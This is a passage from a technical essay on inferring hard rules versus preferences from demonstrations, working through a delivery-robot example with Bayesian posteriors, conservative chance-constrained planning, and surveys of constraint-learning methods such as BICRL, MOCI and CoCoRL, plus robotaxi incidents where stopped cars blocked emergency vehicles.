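| Dislike of strength 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The detours practically rule out the combination of no rule and no dislike, because a demonstrator with neither reason would take the short route on 95% of trips. The other three combinations remain about equally probable.

If the learner keeps only the totals, it has a probability of about 0.67 for a rule and 0.67 for a dislike. Multiplying the remaining 0.33 by 0.33 gives an 11% chance that there is neither, although the detours have almost ruled this out. If the building's manager then confirms that no rule exists, a learner with the joint posterior becomes almost certain of the dislike, while one with only the totals stays at 0.67.

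Economists have a similar problem when they study shoppers, because someone who never buys a brand may dislike it or may never have seen it on the shelf. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) explains that the usual inference from choices to preferences fails if the economist doesn't know which options people had. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes an extreme case in which the available options alone determine what people choose, so their choices contain no information about their preferences. Likewise, if a demonstrator is only allowed to take the detour, taking it is no evidence that they prefer it.

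*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) recovers the joint distribution of options and preferences from repeated purchases by the same households. The method needs either few possible sets of options or a long record of purchases. In the paper's data on breakfast cereals, ignoring uncertainty about which options people had could bias estimates of their preferences.

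### The robot's ten detours

For the delivery robot, consider three readings: a prohibition, a penalty of 5 and a penalty of 10. If the penalty is $w$, the demonstrator takes the detour with probability

$$\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+e^{10-w}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{3-w}} .$$

The probability of a single detour is 0.881 for a penalty of 5 and 0.9991 for a penalty of 10. The likelihood of ten detours in a row is each number raised to the tenth power, or 0.281 and 0.991. Under a prohibition, the detour is the only allowed route, so the likelihood is 1.

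Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for the prohibition and 0.25 for each penalty. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0.5, 0.070 and 0.248, which add up to 0.818. Dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a learner that starts with 0.2 for the prohibition and 0.4 for each penalty.

| Reading | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior | Lower prior on a rule | Posterior |
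|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 1 | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.2 | 0.282 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.281 | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.4 | 0.159 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.991 | 0.25 | 0.303 | 0.4 | 0.559 |

The target task has a reward gap of 18. A planner that adopts only the most probable reading can act differently on identical demonstrations, depending on the prior. If the prior on a prohibition was 0.5, the prohibition is the most probable reading and the planner takes the detour. If that prior was 0.2, the planner adopts the penalty of 10 and enters the zone, with a 28% chance of breaking a real rule. The posterior contains this 28%, but the planner discards it.

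### How the prior decides

Ten detours barely change the odds of a prohibition relative to a penalty of 10. Doubling those odds takes about 760 detours, or about 17 million if the penalty is 20.

| Detours seen | Probability of a prohibition (prior 0.5) | Probability of a prohibition (prior 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

So the two learners still disagree considerably after a thousand trips. Repeating the same job is a very slow way to tell a large penalty from a prohibition. Demonstrations with different reward gaps would be more useful.

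More competent demonstrators make this worse because they make fewer of the accidental crossings that would reveal a penalty. If $\beta$ is 2 instead of 1, ten detours raise the probability of a prohibition from 0.5 to only 0.52. If the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser, the probability stays at 0.5.

Some modelling choices also affect the result more than the evidence does. The calculation assumes that someone following a rule never breaks it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) instead models social norms that people obey most of the time. If a rule-follower strays into the zone on one trip in a hundred, the probability of ten detours under the prohibition falls from 1 to 0.904. This is lower than the 0.991 for a penalty of 10, so the same ten detours now slightly favour the penalty.

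A sensible prior has to use information from outside the demonstrations, such as what the floor markings usually mean or how many similar zones in the building are off limits.

### Priors that exclude one reading

Many existing methods have such a prior built in. Scobee and Sastry assume that all sets of constraints are equally probable beforehand, but they fix the reward, so any penalty missing from it has a prior probability of zero. For the delivery robot, the prohibition would then be practically certain after ten detours.

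Bayesian IRL, the subject of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), excludes the prohibition instead, because its posterior covers only reward functions. With the prohibition removed from the robot's table, the penalty of 5 has a probability of 22% and the penalty of 10 has a probability of 78%. This posterior represents uncertainty about the size of the penalty but not about whether a penalty is the right model. Observing more detours can't correct that, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

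Gaurav and colleagues write that learning rewards and constraints together would require a way to specify which combinations to prefer. The joint prior $P(r,C)$ provides this. But no method published by December 2026 appears to maintain a full joint posterior over a general reward function and a set of hard constraints. The closest methods fix part of the problem in advance or keep only the best-fitting combination.

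### Posteriors over constraints with a known reward

Earlier methods for learning constraints returned a single best guess. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) introduced BICRL, which estimates a posterior over constraints instead. It can learn from incomplete trajectories, from imperfect demonstrators and in random environments. They suggest using the posterior to choose which demonstrations to collect next and to find policies that work well under several possible constraints.

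BICRL takes the reward as known. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, it starts from an uninformative prior and samples a set of forbidden states $C$ together with a multiplier $\lambda$. The sampler visits combinations at random, in proportion to their posterior probability, and the user can take the most probable combination or the average.

The role of $\lambda$ determines whether BICRL can represent a prohibition. In the survey's formula, a move into a forbidden state adds $\lambda\log 0$ to the value of an action, which is minus infinity for any positive $\lambda$. Every marked state would then be strictly forbidden, and the demonstrations would provide no information about the size of $\lambda$. But the survey also describes $\lambda$ as a penalty that BICRL estimates, which makes sense only if the penalty is finite. On that reading, BICRL's posterior covers which states have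 a penalty and how large it is. A "forbidden" state is then a penalised one, and the posterior does not include prohibition as a separate possibility.

An uninformative prior over penalties can also have a large effect. Suppose a learner gives equal prior weight to every penalty between 0 and 20. After ten detours, the average penalty is about 13, so a robot that uses this average enters the zone in the target task. If the range extends to 100, the average is about 53 and the robot stays out. The likelihood is nearly 1 for every penalty above 10, so the result depends mostly on the upper limit the designer chooses.

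Two other methods infer a posterior over constraints that does not include the reward. VICRL, which the survey covers, assigns each action a probability distribution over how acceptable it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) draws possible constraints from its posterior and uses them to generate informative new demonstrations.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan study agents that each have their own desires but share a set of norms. If many agents act against their own interests in the same way, the learner infers a norm. To keep the calculation manageable, the learner approximates the norms as independent. This loses information when two norms could each explain the same behaviour, just as estimating a rule and a dislike separately does.

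### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) extend BICRL to richer data in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and can also say roughly how the differences between the groups compare. The method again takes the ordinary reward as known. For each feature of the environment, it estimates a yes-or-no flag for whether the feature is a constraint and a weight for how severe a violation is.

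The method was tested in a simulated navigation task with two regions to avoid, one with a true penalty of 10 for entering and the other with a penalty of 100. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, the method identified both regions. Its estimates of the penalties improved considerably once the person's feedback indicated that the difference between bad and very bad was about four times that between good and bad.

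This shows how a learner can get information about a restriction's strength that ten detours don't provide, because the demonstrations include violations and a person compares them with the alternatives. But the flag only indicates whether there is a penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown describe their constraints as "soft", and the method would have to store an absolute prohibition as a large number. The sampler explores many combinations but returns only the most probable one.

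### Separating goals or tasks from constraints

*Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) comes close to a joint posterior. Its method divides a single demonstration into stages and infers a goal and a set of hard constraints for each. It samples goals and constraints together because a demonstrator who curves around an obstacle might be aiming for many points along the way, or might be heading for one goal while keeping a fixed distance from the obstacle.

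The constraint is the better explanation to reuse on a new task. In simulation, a robot arm learned from one demonstration to pass a clamp along a straight pipe, then had to do the same with bent pipes. On the most complicated pipe, the method that also inferred constraints succeeded in at least 95 of 100 attempts, while the version that inferred only goals failed every time, and adding more goals did not help.

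However, the reward in this method is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so it cannot represent a dislike, however weak or strong. If the delivery robot's demonstrator merely disliked the marked zone, the method could account for the detour only by inferring an extra goal or a hard constraint. Like Papadimitriou and Brown, Park and colleagues use only the most probable result.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) allows a more general reward. The method first uses IRL to learn an overall reward and then splits it in two. The designer lists the features that matter for the task, and the method looks for the reward based on those features that best reproduces the expert's behaviour. The rest of the overall reward becomes the constraint. In a new task, a constrained solver finds a new multiplier for the constraint.

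In one of their tests, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The task reward could depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so the method had to capture the need to keep the object upright in the constraint. Across their simulated tasks, which also included wiping a surface and following a wall, the method's success rates in new situations were up to 72% higher than those of the next best method.

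The split depends on the designer's list. If the delivery robot's list contains only travel time and the destination, the method treats avoiding the zone as a constraint, even if the demonstrator merely disliked the zone. If the list also includes being in the zone, the method may attribute the avoidance to the task reward, and the robot then stops avoiding the zone when the task changes. The method therefore separates what belongs to the task from what doesn't, which is not the same as separating rules from dislikes.

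### Fitting constraints and preferences together

Shah and colleagues fit both parts in their 2026 method, MOCI. They assume that several types of expert share the same hard constraints but have different preferences, which MOCI stores as weights on types of terrain. The method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

- It estimates the probability that each type of expert produced each trajectory.
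- It adjusts the weights to fit the trajectories and then adds forbidden cells one at a time, choosing the cell that raises the likelihood most. It stops adding cells when the improvement falls below a threshold.

MOCI returns a set of weights for each type of expert and a single set of forbidden cells. It estimates the probability that a given expert produced a trajectory, but not the probability that a cell is forbidden rather than just unpopular.

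The order of the steps therefore matters. Suppose the delivery robot's learner works like MOCI and treats the marked zone as its own type of terrain. If the zone's weight is still 0, forbidding the zone raises the log-likelihood by 3.05 per trip. This is above the suggested threshold range of 0.01 to 2 that Shah and colleagues cite, so the learner adds the constraint. If the learner has already lowered the weight to −5, the improvement is only 0.13. At a weight of −10, it is 0.0009, below the whole range, so the learner keeps the penalty of 10 and never records the prohibition.

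A related effect appears in the experiment with water tiles, where MOCI forbade the tiles and also learned a negative water weight for both types of expert. Once all the water tiles are in the constraint set, no allowed trajectory touches water, so further training cannot change that weight. Its size depends on its starting value and on what MOCI learned before adding the constraints.

Shah and colleagues warn that setting the threshold too low causes the reverse error, in which MOCI treats a tile that the experts merely disliked as forbidden. MOCI also forbids some harmless cells only because no expert visited them. Over 50 random sets of demonstrations, with a threshold of 0.05, about 13% of the cells it marked as forbidden were allowed, and it missed about 4.5% of the forbidden cells. False constraints became less common with more demonstrations and slightly more common when the grid grew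 but the number of demonstrations stayed at 20.

Forbidding one of these harmless cells, which no good route crosses, hardly changes the likelihood, so a posterior would keep the cell's probability of being forbidden close to the prior. MOCI has to label each cell as forbidden or allowed, and its output doesn't distinguish a cell that the experts clearly went around from one that they had no reason to visit.

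### Keeping every explanation that fits

A learner can also preserve the link between reward and constraint without using probabilities. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, keep every combination of objective and constraint that is consistent with the demonstrations. A state is guaranteed unsafe if all the remaining combinations forbid it, and guaranteed safe if all of them allow it. Otherwise, the method labels the state uncertain.

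How much the method can learn depends on which objectives the designer considers possible. In one example, demonstrators travel around a box-shaped obstacle. The designer first allows objectives with two adjustable weights, which can be negative, so the demonstrators might have wanted a long path. That would explain their behaviour without any obstacle, so the method cannot classify any state as safe or unsafe. The designer then allows objectives with 20 weights, all positive, so every objective favours shorter paths, and the method recovers the obstacle exactly.

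For the delivery robot, the marked zone is guaranteed unsafe if the designer rules out a dislike of the zone in advance. If a dislike of any strength is possible, no number of detours is enough for the method to determine whether the zone is unsafe. The method needs no prior, but it therefore treats a prohibition with a probability of 28% the same as one with 61%.

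## Treating a possible prohibition as a real one

With a prior of 0.5 on a rule, the probabilities after the ten detours were 0.611 for a prohibition, 0.086 for a penalty of 5 and 0.303 for a penalty of 10. The robot is still unsure which applies when it has to choose between the target task's short route, worth 30, and its detour, worth 12. The cautious choice is to take the detour unless a real prohibition is very unlikely.

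### The conservative rule

The conservative policy earns as much as it can in the target task while keeping the probability of breaking a real prohibition at or below a chosen limit $\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{r'}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(\pi \text{ violates } C \mid \mathcal{D}\big) \le \delta .$$

Here $r'$ is the target reward and $C$ is the true set of constraints, which is uncertain. The probability comes from the joint posterior. With $\delta$ at 5%, a policy that enters the zone is ineligible because it has a 61% chance of breaking a rule. The robot therefore takes the detour, and would even if the short route earned 3,000. If a restriction passes the test, the demonstrator may still have disliked what it covers, so the designer should subtract the expected penalty from the target reward.

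The word "violates" needs care. Suppose the robot entered the zone at random on 8% of trips. The chance of breaking a rule on any one trip would be 0.08 × 0.611, or just under 5%. But if the zone is off limits, the robot would almost certainly break the rule within a hundred trips. To close this loophole, a policy has to count as violating a hard constraint if it has any chance of entering the forbidden region. (Where every route carries a small risk of an accident, the designer would have to allow a small budget instead.)

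The closest published version is in Chou, Ozay and Berenson's *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020). They find all the constraints of a given form that could explain the demonstrations, treat them as equally likely, and look for the optimal plan among those that are safe with at least a chosen probability. Calculating that probability exactly is intractable in general, so their planner counts only some of the constraints that a plan satisfies. Its plans therefore meet the chosen probability but may not be optimal.

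In one simulation, a quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. No plan could satisfy every possible constraint in the time available, so the planner searched for the safest one. This planner averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that sampled possible constraints and enforced as many as it could averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only regions known to be unsafe averaged 9.10.

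The quadrotor's problem differs from the delivery robot's in two ways. The quadrotor's belief covers where the constraints are, but not whether the demonstrator was avoiding something out of dislike. The quadrotor also had sensors that detected violations, so it could correct its belief during the flight, whereas a delivery robot that drives into a marked zone may not detect that it has broken a rule.

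### Other ways to use the posterior

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes how earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods handle uncertainty about the reward. Some plan for the average reward function, some for the most probable one, and some for the worst one that fits the demonstrations.

To average the penalties, the robot needs a number for the prohibition. If it leaves the prohibition out, the other two readings average 8.9. The short route is then worth about 21, so the robot enters the zone. If it counts the prohibition as a penalty of 100, the average is about 65 and the robot takes the detour, though it would still enter the zone for a job with a reward gap of 70. As *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the mean reward function, so the uncertainty itself has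 no effect.

Adopting the most probable reading leads to the detour here, but it would lead the learner with the lower prior into the zone, because that learner puts the chance of a rule at only 28%.

The most cautious rule forbids anything with any chance of being off limits. The next table compares these rules for both priors and for an unmarked corridor with a 2% chance of being off limits. The corridor has the same gap of 18, and there is no possibility that the demonstrator dislikes it.

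| Rule | Zone, 61% | Zone, 28% | Corridor, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, leaving out the prohibition | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Average, counting it as 100 | Detour | Detour | Enters |
| Most probable reading | Detour | Enters | Enters |
| Forbid anything possible | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Conservative rule, limit of 5% | Detour | Detour | Enters |

A weakness of the conservative rule is that it accounts for how likely a violation is but not how bad it would be. Brown and colleagues make this criticism of value at risk, a measure from finance that gives the outcome at a chosen percentile but not how much worse the outcomes beyond it could be. They prefer conditional value at risk, which averages the outcomes in the worst few percent of cases, and they let the designer weigh it against the expected reward.

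A rule against using the unmarked corridor exists in two-fifths of the worst 5% of cases. If breaking that rule causes harm $H$, measured in units of reward, the corridor is worth $30-0.4H$ by this measure. The robot would use the corridor only if $H$ were below 45, whereas the conservative rule would allow it even if the harm were catastrophic.

### Planning for the worst reward

*Inverse Reward Design* uses worst-case planning to guard against a designer's mistakes. The designer writes a reward for a grid of dirt and grass, and the robot later has to cross a grid that also contains lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the first grid, so the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It samples possible reward functions from the resulting posterior and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. In the experiments,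 this robot reached lava less often than one that took the written reward literally.

This kind of planning protects the robot only against possibilities in its sample. If the delivery robot's posterior contained only the penalties of 5 and 10, the short route would be worth 20 in the worst case, and the robot would enter the zone. Even a reading in the posterior may be missing from the sample. In 50 draws, a reading with a probability of 2% appears at least once about 64% of the time, so the number of draws implicitly limits risk.

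### One limit for the whole policy

Suppose a delivery route crosses ten marked zones, each with an independent 4% chance of being off limits. Each zone passes a test that allows up to a 5% chance of prohibition. But the chance that all ten are open is $0.96^{10}\approx 0.66$, so the route has a 34% chance of breaking at least one prohibition. If the 5% limit applied to the whole policy, the robot could cross only one zone, since crossing two would raise the risk to almost 8%. It could cross all ten only if each zone's chance of being off limits were below about 0.5%.

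This calculation changes if the zones are related. If someone painted all ten markings for the same reason, the zones may be either all off limits or all open, in which case the total risk is only 4%. The robot therefore needs the joint probabilities, just as it does for a rule and a dislike.

The limit also has to cover all the robot's jobs together. If each of ten jobs crosses a different new zone, the chance of breaking at least one rule is again 34%, even though each job is within the limit on its own. Crossing the same zone on a hundred trips leaves the chance at 4%, because the uncertainty is about whether a rule exists, but if it does, the robot will have broken it on every trip.

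*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) applies the limit to whole paths. Its planner builds a path point by point. Before adding a point, it calculates the probability that the entire path so far is safe, taking into account that neighbouring points tend to be safe or unsafe together. For example, a path of 50 points, each 99% likely to be safe, is about 61% likely to be safe if the points are independent, but 99% likely if they are all safe or all unsafe together. When the required probability was 90%, all the plans in the paper for a simulated car and a quadrotor obeyed the true constraint.

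Uncertainty about a rule is different from randomness in the environment, such as a robot slipping on a wet floor. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, handle the two separately. For randomness, they limit a risk measure of the total cost, such as its conditional value at risk, instead of the expected cost. For uncertainty about the rule, they generate extra trajectories to train the constraint model on situations that the original data don't cover.

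### Learning a constraint that is probably strict enough

A designer can also build caution into the learned constraint itself. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. If the method succeeds at that level, any policy that obeys the learned constraint has at most a 10% chance of violating the true one. This satisfies the conservative rule with a 10% limit, but it is more than the rule requires, because the learned constraint has to be strict enough even where the robot never goes.

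The method estimates what fraction of people would judge a trajectory safe, and represents its uncertainty with a beta distribution, which is standard for unknown proportions. Subramanian and colleagues use a low percentile of this distribution where other methods would use the mean. For a confidence of 90%, they use the 10th percentile. For example, a beta distribution that starts out uniform has a mean of 0.90 and a 10th percentile of 0.77 after eight trajectories that count as safe and none that count as unsafe. After 98 safe trajectories, these rise to 0.99 and 0.98. More data therefore loosen the constraint at the same level of confidence, and users can collect demonstrations until the resulting policy gets enough reward.

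In tests with a confidence of 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% during training on four of five simulated robots. The exception was a pendulum that was also difficult for other methods. The researchers treat this as agreement with the chosen confidence, but the confidence is the chance that the learned constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of trajectories that break the true constraint. A learned constraint that is too loose in one place might lead to a violation on every trajectory or on none. The method also takes its percentile separately for each trajectory, so it may have the same problem as a separate test for each zone.

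The reward is again known, so the method represents uncertainty about how strict the constraint is, but not about whether the demonstrator was following a preference. Among the 2026 methods, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* aims for a constraint equivalent to the true one rather than one that is stricter with a chosen probability. Papadopoulos and Vouros weigh caution against reward. None of these methods can apply the conservative rule in full, because that requires a joint posterior over rewards and constraints.

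### The argument for caution

The argument for treating the zone as off limits has four premises:

1. Breaking a real prohibition does more harm than the robot loses by taking the detour.
2. The posterior gives the prohibition a substantial probability.
3. More demonstrations of the source task can't remove that probability.
4. The robot has a safe alternative.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The robot is certain to lose the extra reward if it stays out, but entering does the harm only if the rule exists. Suppose breaking the rule does a harm of 20, more than the gap of 18. With a 61% chance of a rule, the expected harm is about 12. The possible dislikes add about 3.5, and the total is still less than 18, so entering would be better on average. The first premise therefore has to require that the harm exceed the lost reward by enough to make up for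 the chance that there is no rule.

It is hard to tell whether the harm is that large, because the demonstrations contain no information about it. If a rule required the detour, people would take it whether it kept them away from wet paint or an unguarded machine. Brown and colleagues compare a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. A mistake by the car could be far worse.

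The second premise can fail if the prior is low. If the learner had started with a 0.1% probability that a rule existed, ten detours would have raised it to only about 0.16%, far below a 5% limit. The case for caution therefore depends mostly on evidence from outside the demonstrations.

The claim about source data is stronger, because more detours can't be evidence against a rule that people never break. But a single crossing would rule out such a rule, and a demonstrator who only mildly disliked crossing would eventually cross by accident. The premise therefore holds as long as the demonstrator keeps taking the detour.

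The delivery robot has a safe alternative, since the demonstrator took the detour ten times. On another job, the only door might be inside the zone. The robot could then stand still, and one planning method in *Inverse Reward Design* encourages this by giving the starting position the same value under every reward function. The robot therefore tends to stay there when it is very uncertain about everything else. But standing still isn't always safe, because the robot might be blocking a fire exit or carrying the defibrillator.

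### The break-even harm

How much harm would justify the detour? Let $H$ be the harm of breaking a real prohibition, in units of reward. Entering the zone is worth, on average,

$$30 - 0.611H - 0.086\times 5 - 0.303\times 10 \;\approx\; 26.5 - 0.611H .$$

The detour is worth 12, so the two routes are equally good when $H$ is about 24. If the harm is greater than that, the robot should take the detour, and if it is smaller, the robot should go through the zone. The break-even harm rises when a rule is less likely or the short route earns more:

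| Probability of a prohibition | Short route earns 30 | Short route earns 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 24 | 73 |
| 28% | 41 | 148 |
| 2% (unmarked corridor) | 900 | 2,400 |

Someone who puts the harm at 50 would keep the robot out of the zone on the first job and send it in on the second. A frozen penalty would do the same, but here the designer has chosen the number deliberately. The calculation is only as reliable as that number, which nobody in the example has specified.

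Any limit above zero accepts some chance of a violation in return for reward. The conservative rule therefore doesn't fully meet the objection that a prohibition should not be traded against reward, even though it doesn't require a figure for the prohibition's harm. If no dislike is possible, a 5% limit gives the same borderline as a harm of 360 when the gap is 18, since 5% of 360 is 18, and as a harm of 960 when the gap is 48. A fixed limit thus acts like a harm that grows with the reward on offer.

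This is what a designer would want for a rule that protects people, because no delivery fee should justify breaking it. But suppose the rule protects a floor that costs 100 to repair, and there is a 6% chance that the rule exists. With a 5% limit, the robot would give up a gain of 48 to avoid an expected loss of 6. The better choice between the conservative rule and the average therefore depends on whether people would set aside the possible prohibition for enough money.

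### Tiny probabilities of large harms

If the harm can be very large, caution seems to rule out almost everything. With a harm of 1,000,000 and a gap of 18, a 0.0018% probability that a route is prohibited would be enough to rule it out. The learner could hardly get the probability below that for any corridor the demonstrator had no reason to use, since the detours provide almost no evidence about it. The robot would then have to stay on the tiles the demonstrator used. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway because its designers optimised only for unlikely disasters.

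The limit in the conservative rule is one answer to this objection. With a limit of 5%, the robot can ignore remote possibilities as long as they don't add up to more than 5% over everything it does. But the limit is arbitrary, because it allows a route with a risk of 4.9% and forbids one with a risk of 5.1%. It also allows a 4% chance of injuring someone while forbidding a 6% chance of smudging wet paint. A designer could reduce this problem by setting different limits for different kinds of rule, but would then have to consider after all how much harm breaking each kind would do.

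Another answer is to put an upper bound on the harm. If no violation can do more than 1,000 units of harm, the robot can take a route with a gap of 18 whenever the chance of a rule is below 1.8%. But a large enough reward can then justify breaking any rule.

The robot could also ask someone whether a rule exists. With a certain answer, it would take the detour for 12 if there was a rule, and otherwise enter for 20 or 25 after the penalty. This averages about 15.5, compared with 12 for always taking the detour, so the answer is worth about 3.5 units on this job alone. The robot can ask without estimating the harm, but someone who knows the answer has to be available.

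*Inverse Reward Design* suggests the same remedy. In the paper's example, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava but also a giant pot of gold. The robot could ask the designer follow-up questions to tell the two apart. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops such questions, using small sets of candidate reward functions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with worst-case planning.

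### Guaranteed safety without a prior

CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, allows only behaviour that is safe under every set of constraints consistent with the demonstrations, and it needs no prior. It describes a policy by its feature expectations, the discounted totals of measured quantities such as time spent above the speed limit. Each cost must be a weighted sum of these features, but the weights and budgets can be unknown.

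The safe set contains every policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. If $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ is the list of totals for policy $\pi$, and $\pi_1^*,\dots,\pi_k^*$ are the demonstrated policies, then

$$\mathcal{S}=\Big\{\pi : \mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*),\;\; a_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i=1\Big\}.$$

Geometrically, this is the convex hull of the demonstrated points, the shape that a rubber band would form around them in two dimensions.

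Theorem 1 states that every policy in this set is safe if the demonstrated policies are safe. Each cost is a weighted sum of the features, so the cost of an averaged policy is the same average of the demonstrated policies' costs. None of those costs exceeds the budget, so their average can't either. The proof holds even if the demonstrators perform their tasks poorly.

Suppose there are two features, the minutes per delivery spent in a shared corridor and in a loading bay. Three demonstrators have totals of (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), so the safe set is the triangle with those corners. A policy with totals of (2, 1) is safe because it is halfway between the first two demonstrators. A policy with totals of (3, 1) is outside the triangle, even though neither total exceeds the demonstrators' maximum for that feature. It might be safe if the corridor and the loading bay had separate limits. But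 the real rule could be that corridor minutes plus twice the loading-bay minutes must not exceed 4. All three demonstrators obey that rule, but the (3, 1) policy would break it, since 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

The same is true of every policy outside the set (Corollary 1). Each one is unsafe under some constraints for which all the demonstrations are still optimal. In the proof, the true limits run exactly along the edges of the hull. The demonstrations don't rule this out, so no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. Knowing the demonstrators' rewards wouldn't help, because a demonstrated policy that is the best in a larger permitted set is still the best if that set shrinks to the hull.

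For the marked zone, this method doesn't need to distinguish a prohibition from a preference. No demonstrator spent time there, so any policy that enters the zone is outside the hull, as long as time in the zone is one of the features. If the features don't distinguish the zone from the rest of the floor, the method can't protect it.

In practice, a learner must estimate the feature expectations from a limited number of trips. Lindner and colleagues show that with enough trips, any amount by which the costs exceed their budgets is very likely to be small. To keep the costs fully within budget with high probability, they suggest allowing only policies that would be in the hull wherever the true points lie within their margins of error. With too few trips, there may be no such policies.

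The method allows little new behaviour. If the target reward is also a weighted sum of the features, some corner of the hull always has the highest reward, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. The robot can then do no better than repeat the demonstration that scores highest under the new reward. The delivery robot's demonstrator did the same thing on all ten trips, so the hull is a single point, and the robot has to reproduce the same feature totals whatever the new reward is.

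## What caution costs and which data reduce the cost

A robot that always takes the detour never enters the marked zone, but it gives up reward if no rule forbids entering. In the target task, the detour earns it 12. If the demonstrator merely disliked the zone with a strength of 5, the short route would have earned 25 after the penalty, so the robot loses 13 units per trip. With a dislike of 10, it loses 8. If the rule exists, the robot loses nothing, because the detour is the best permitted route.

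With the posterior from the ten detours, the average loss per trip is

$$0.611\times 0 \;+\; 0.086\times 13 \;+\; 0.303\times 8 \;\approx\; 3.5 .$$

This average combines a 61% chance that the robot loses nothing on any trip with a 39% chance that it loses 8 or 13 on every trip. In the worst case, it would lose 1,300 over a hundred trips. The learner with the lower prior on a rule loses about 6.5 per trip on average. On the later job, where the short route earns 60, the first learner's average loss rises to about 15.

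### What CoCoRL's caution cost

CoCoRL guarantees safety by allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. In Lindner and colleagues' driving experiments, it needed about 200 demonstrations before its policies earned high returns. When the safe set was small, their random search sometimes found no policy inside it. The program then switched to a controller that waits in front of the junction, which violates no constraint but earns a return of zero.

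Part of this loss comes from the search rather than the caution itself. The safe set always contains at least the demonstrated policies, so a better search would need the fallback less often.

The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how many features the method considers. In simpler tests, Lindner and colleagues needed more demonstrations when there were more features, while the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference. The driving simulation has nine features, but the researchers gave CoCoRL only the four that the constraints limit. With all nine, it would have needed more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to learn that the other five were harmless. A designer can therefore use fewer demonstrations by leaving features out, but only if they are sure that no rule concerns those features.

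### When standing still is unsafe

The waiting controller counts as safe in the simulation because none of the four constraints covers blocking the junction. On real streets, a stopped car can be dangerous, as incidents with driverless taxis show, although the accounts of these incidents don't involve constraints learned from demonstrations.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, and the backlog of requests made some cars wait so long that they added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) includes a report of cars blocking emergency vehicles and warns that hundreds of stopped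 robotaxis could put lives at risk after an earthquake.

In Austin, a Waymo car briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a deadly shooting, until a police officer got in the car and drove it away. The head of the local ambulance service told CBS News that he didn't believe the incident had affected any patients (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, July 2026) reported that the US road safety regulator had found a pattern of such interference and was demanding a solution from manufacturers.

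A designer can add obstruction to the list of possible violations, but then the conservative rule may leave the robot with no eligible policy. Suppose the robot has stopped in a doorway that has a 20% chance of being a fire exit, and the only way out is through the marked zone, which has a 61% chance of being off limits. Staying and leaving both exceed a 5% limit on the chance of a violation. Staying is less likely to be a violation, but the designer still has to estimate the harms, because leaving does less harm on average if blocking a fire exit is more than about three times as harmful as entering the zone.

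### Whether a cautious learner can generalise

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay what experts have already done. They argue that the learner therefore can't generalise meaningfully and may do extremely badly on a new task.

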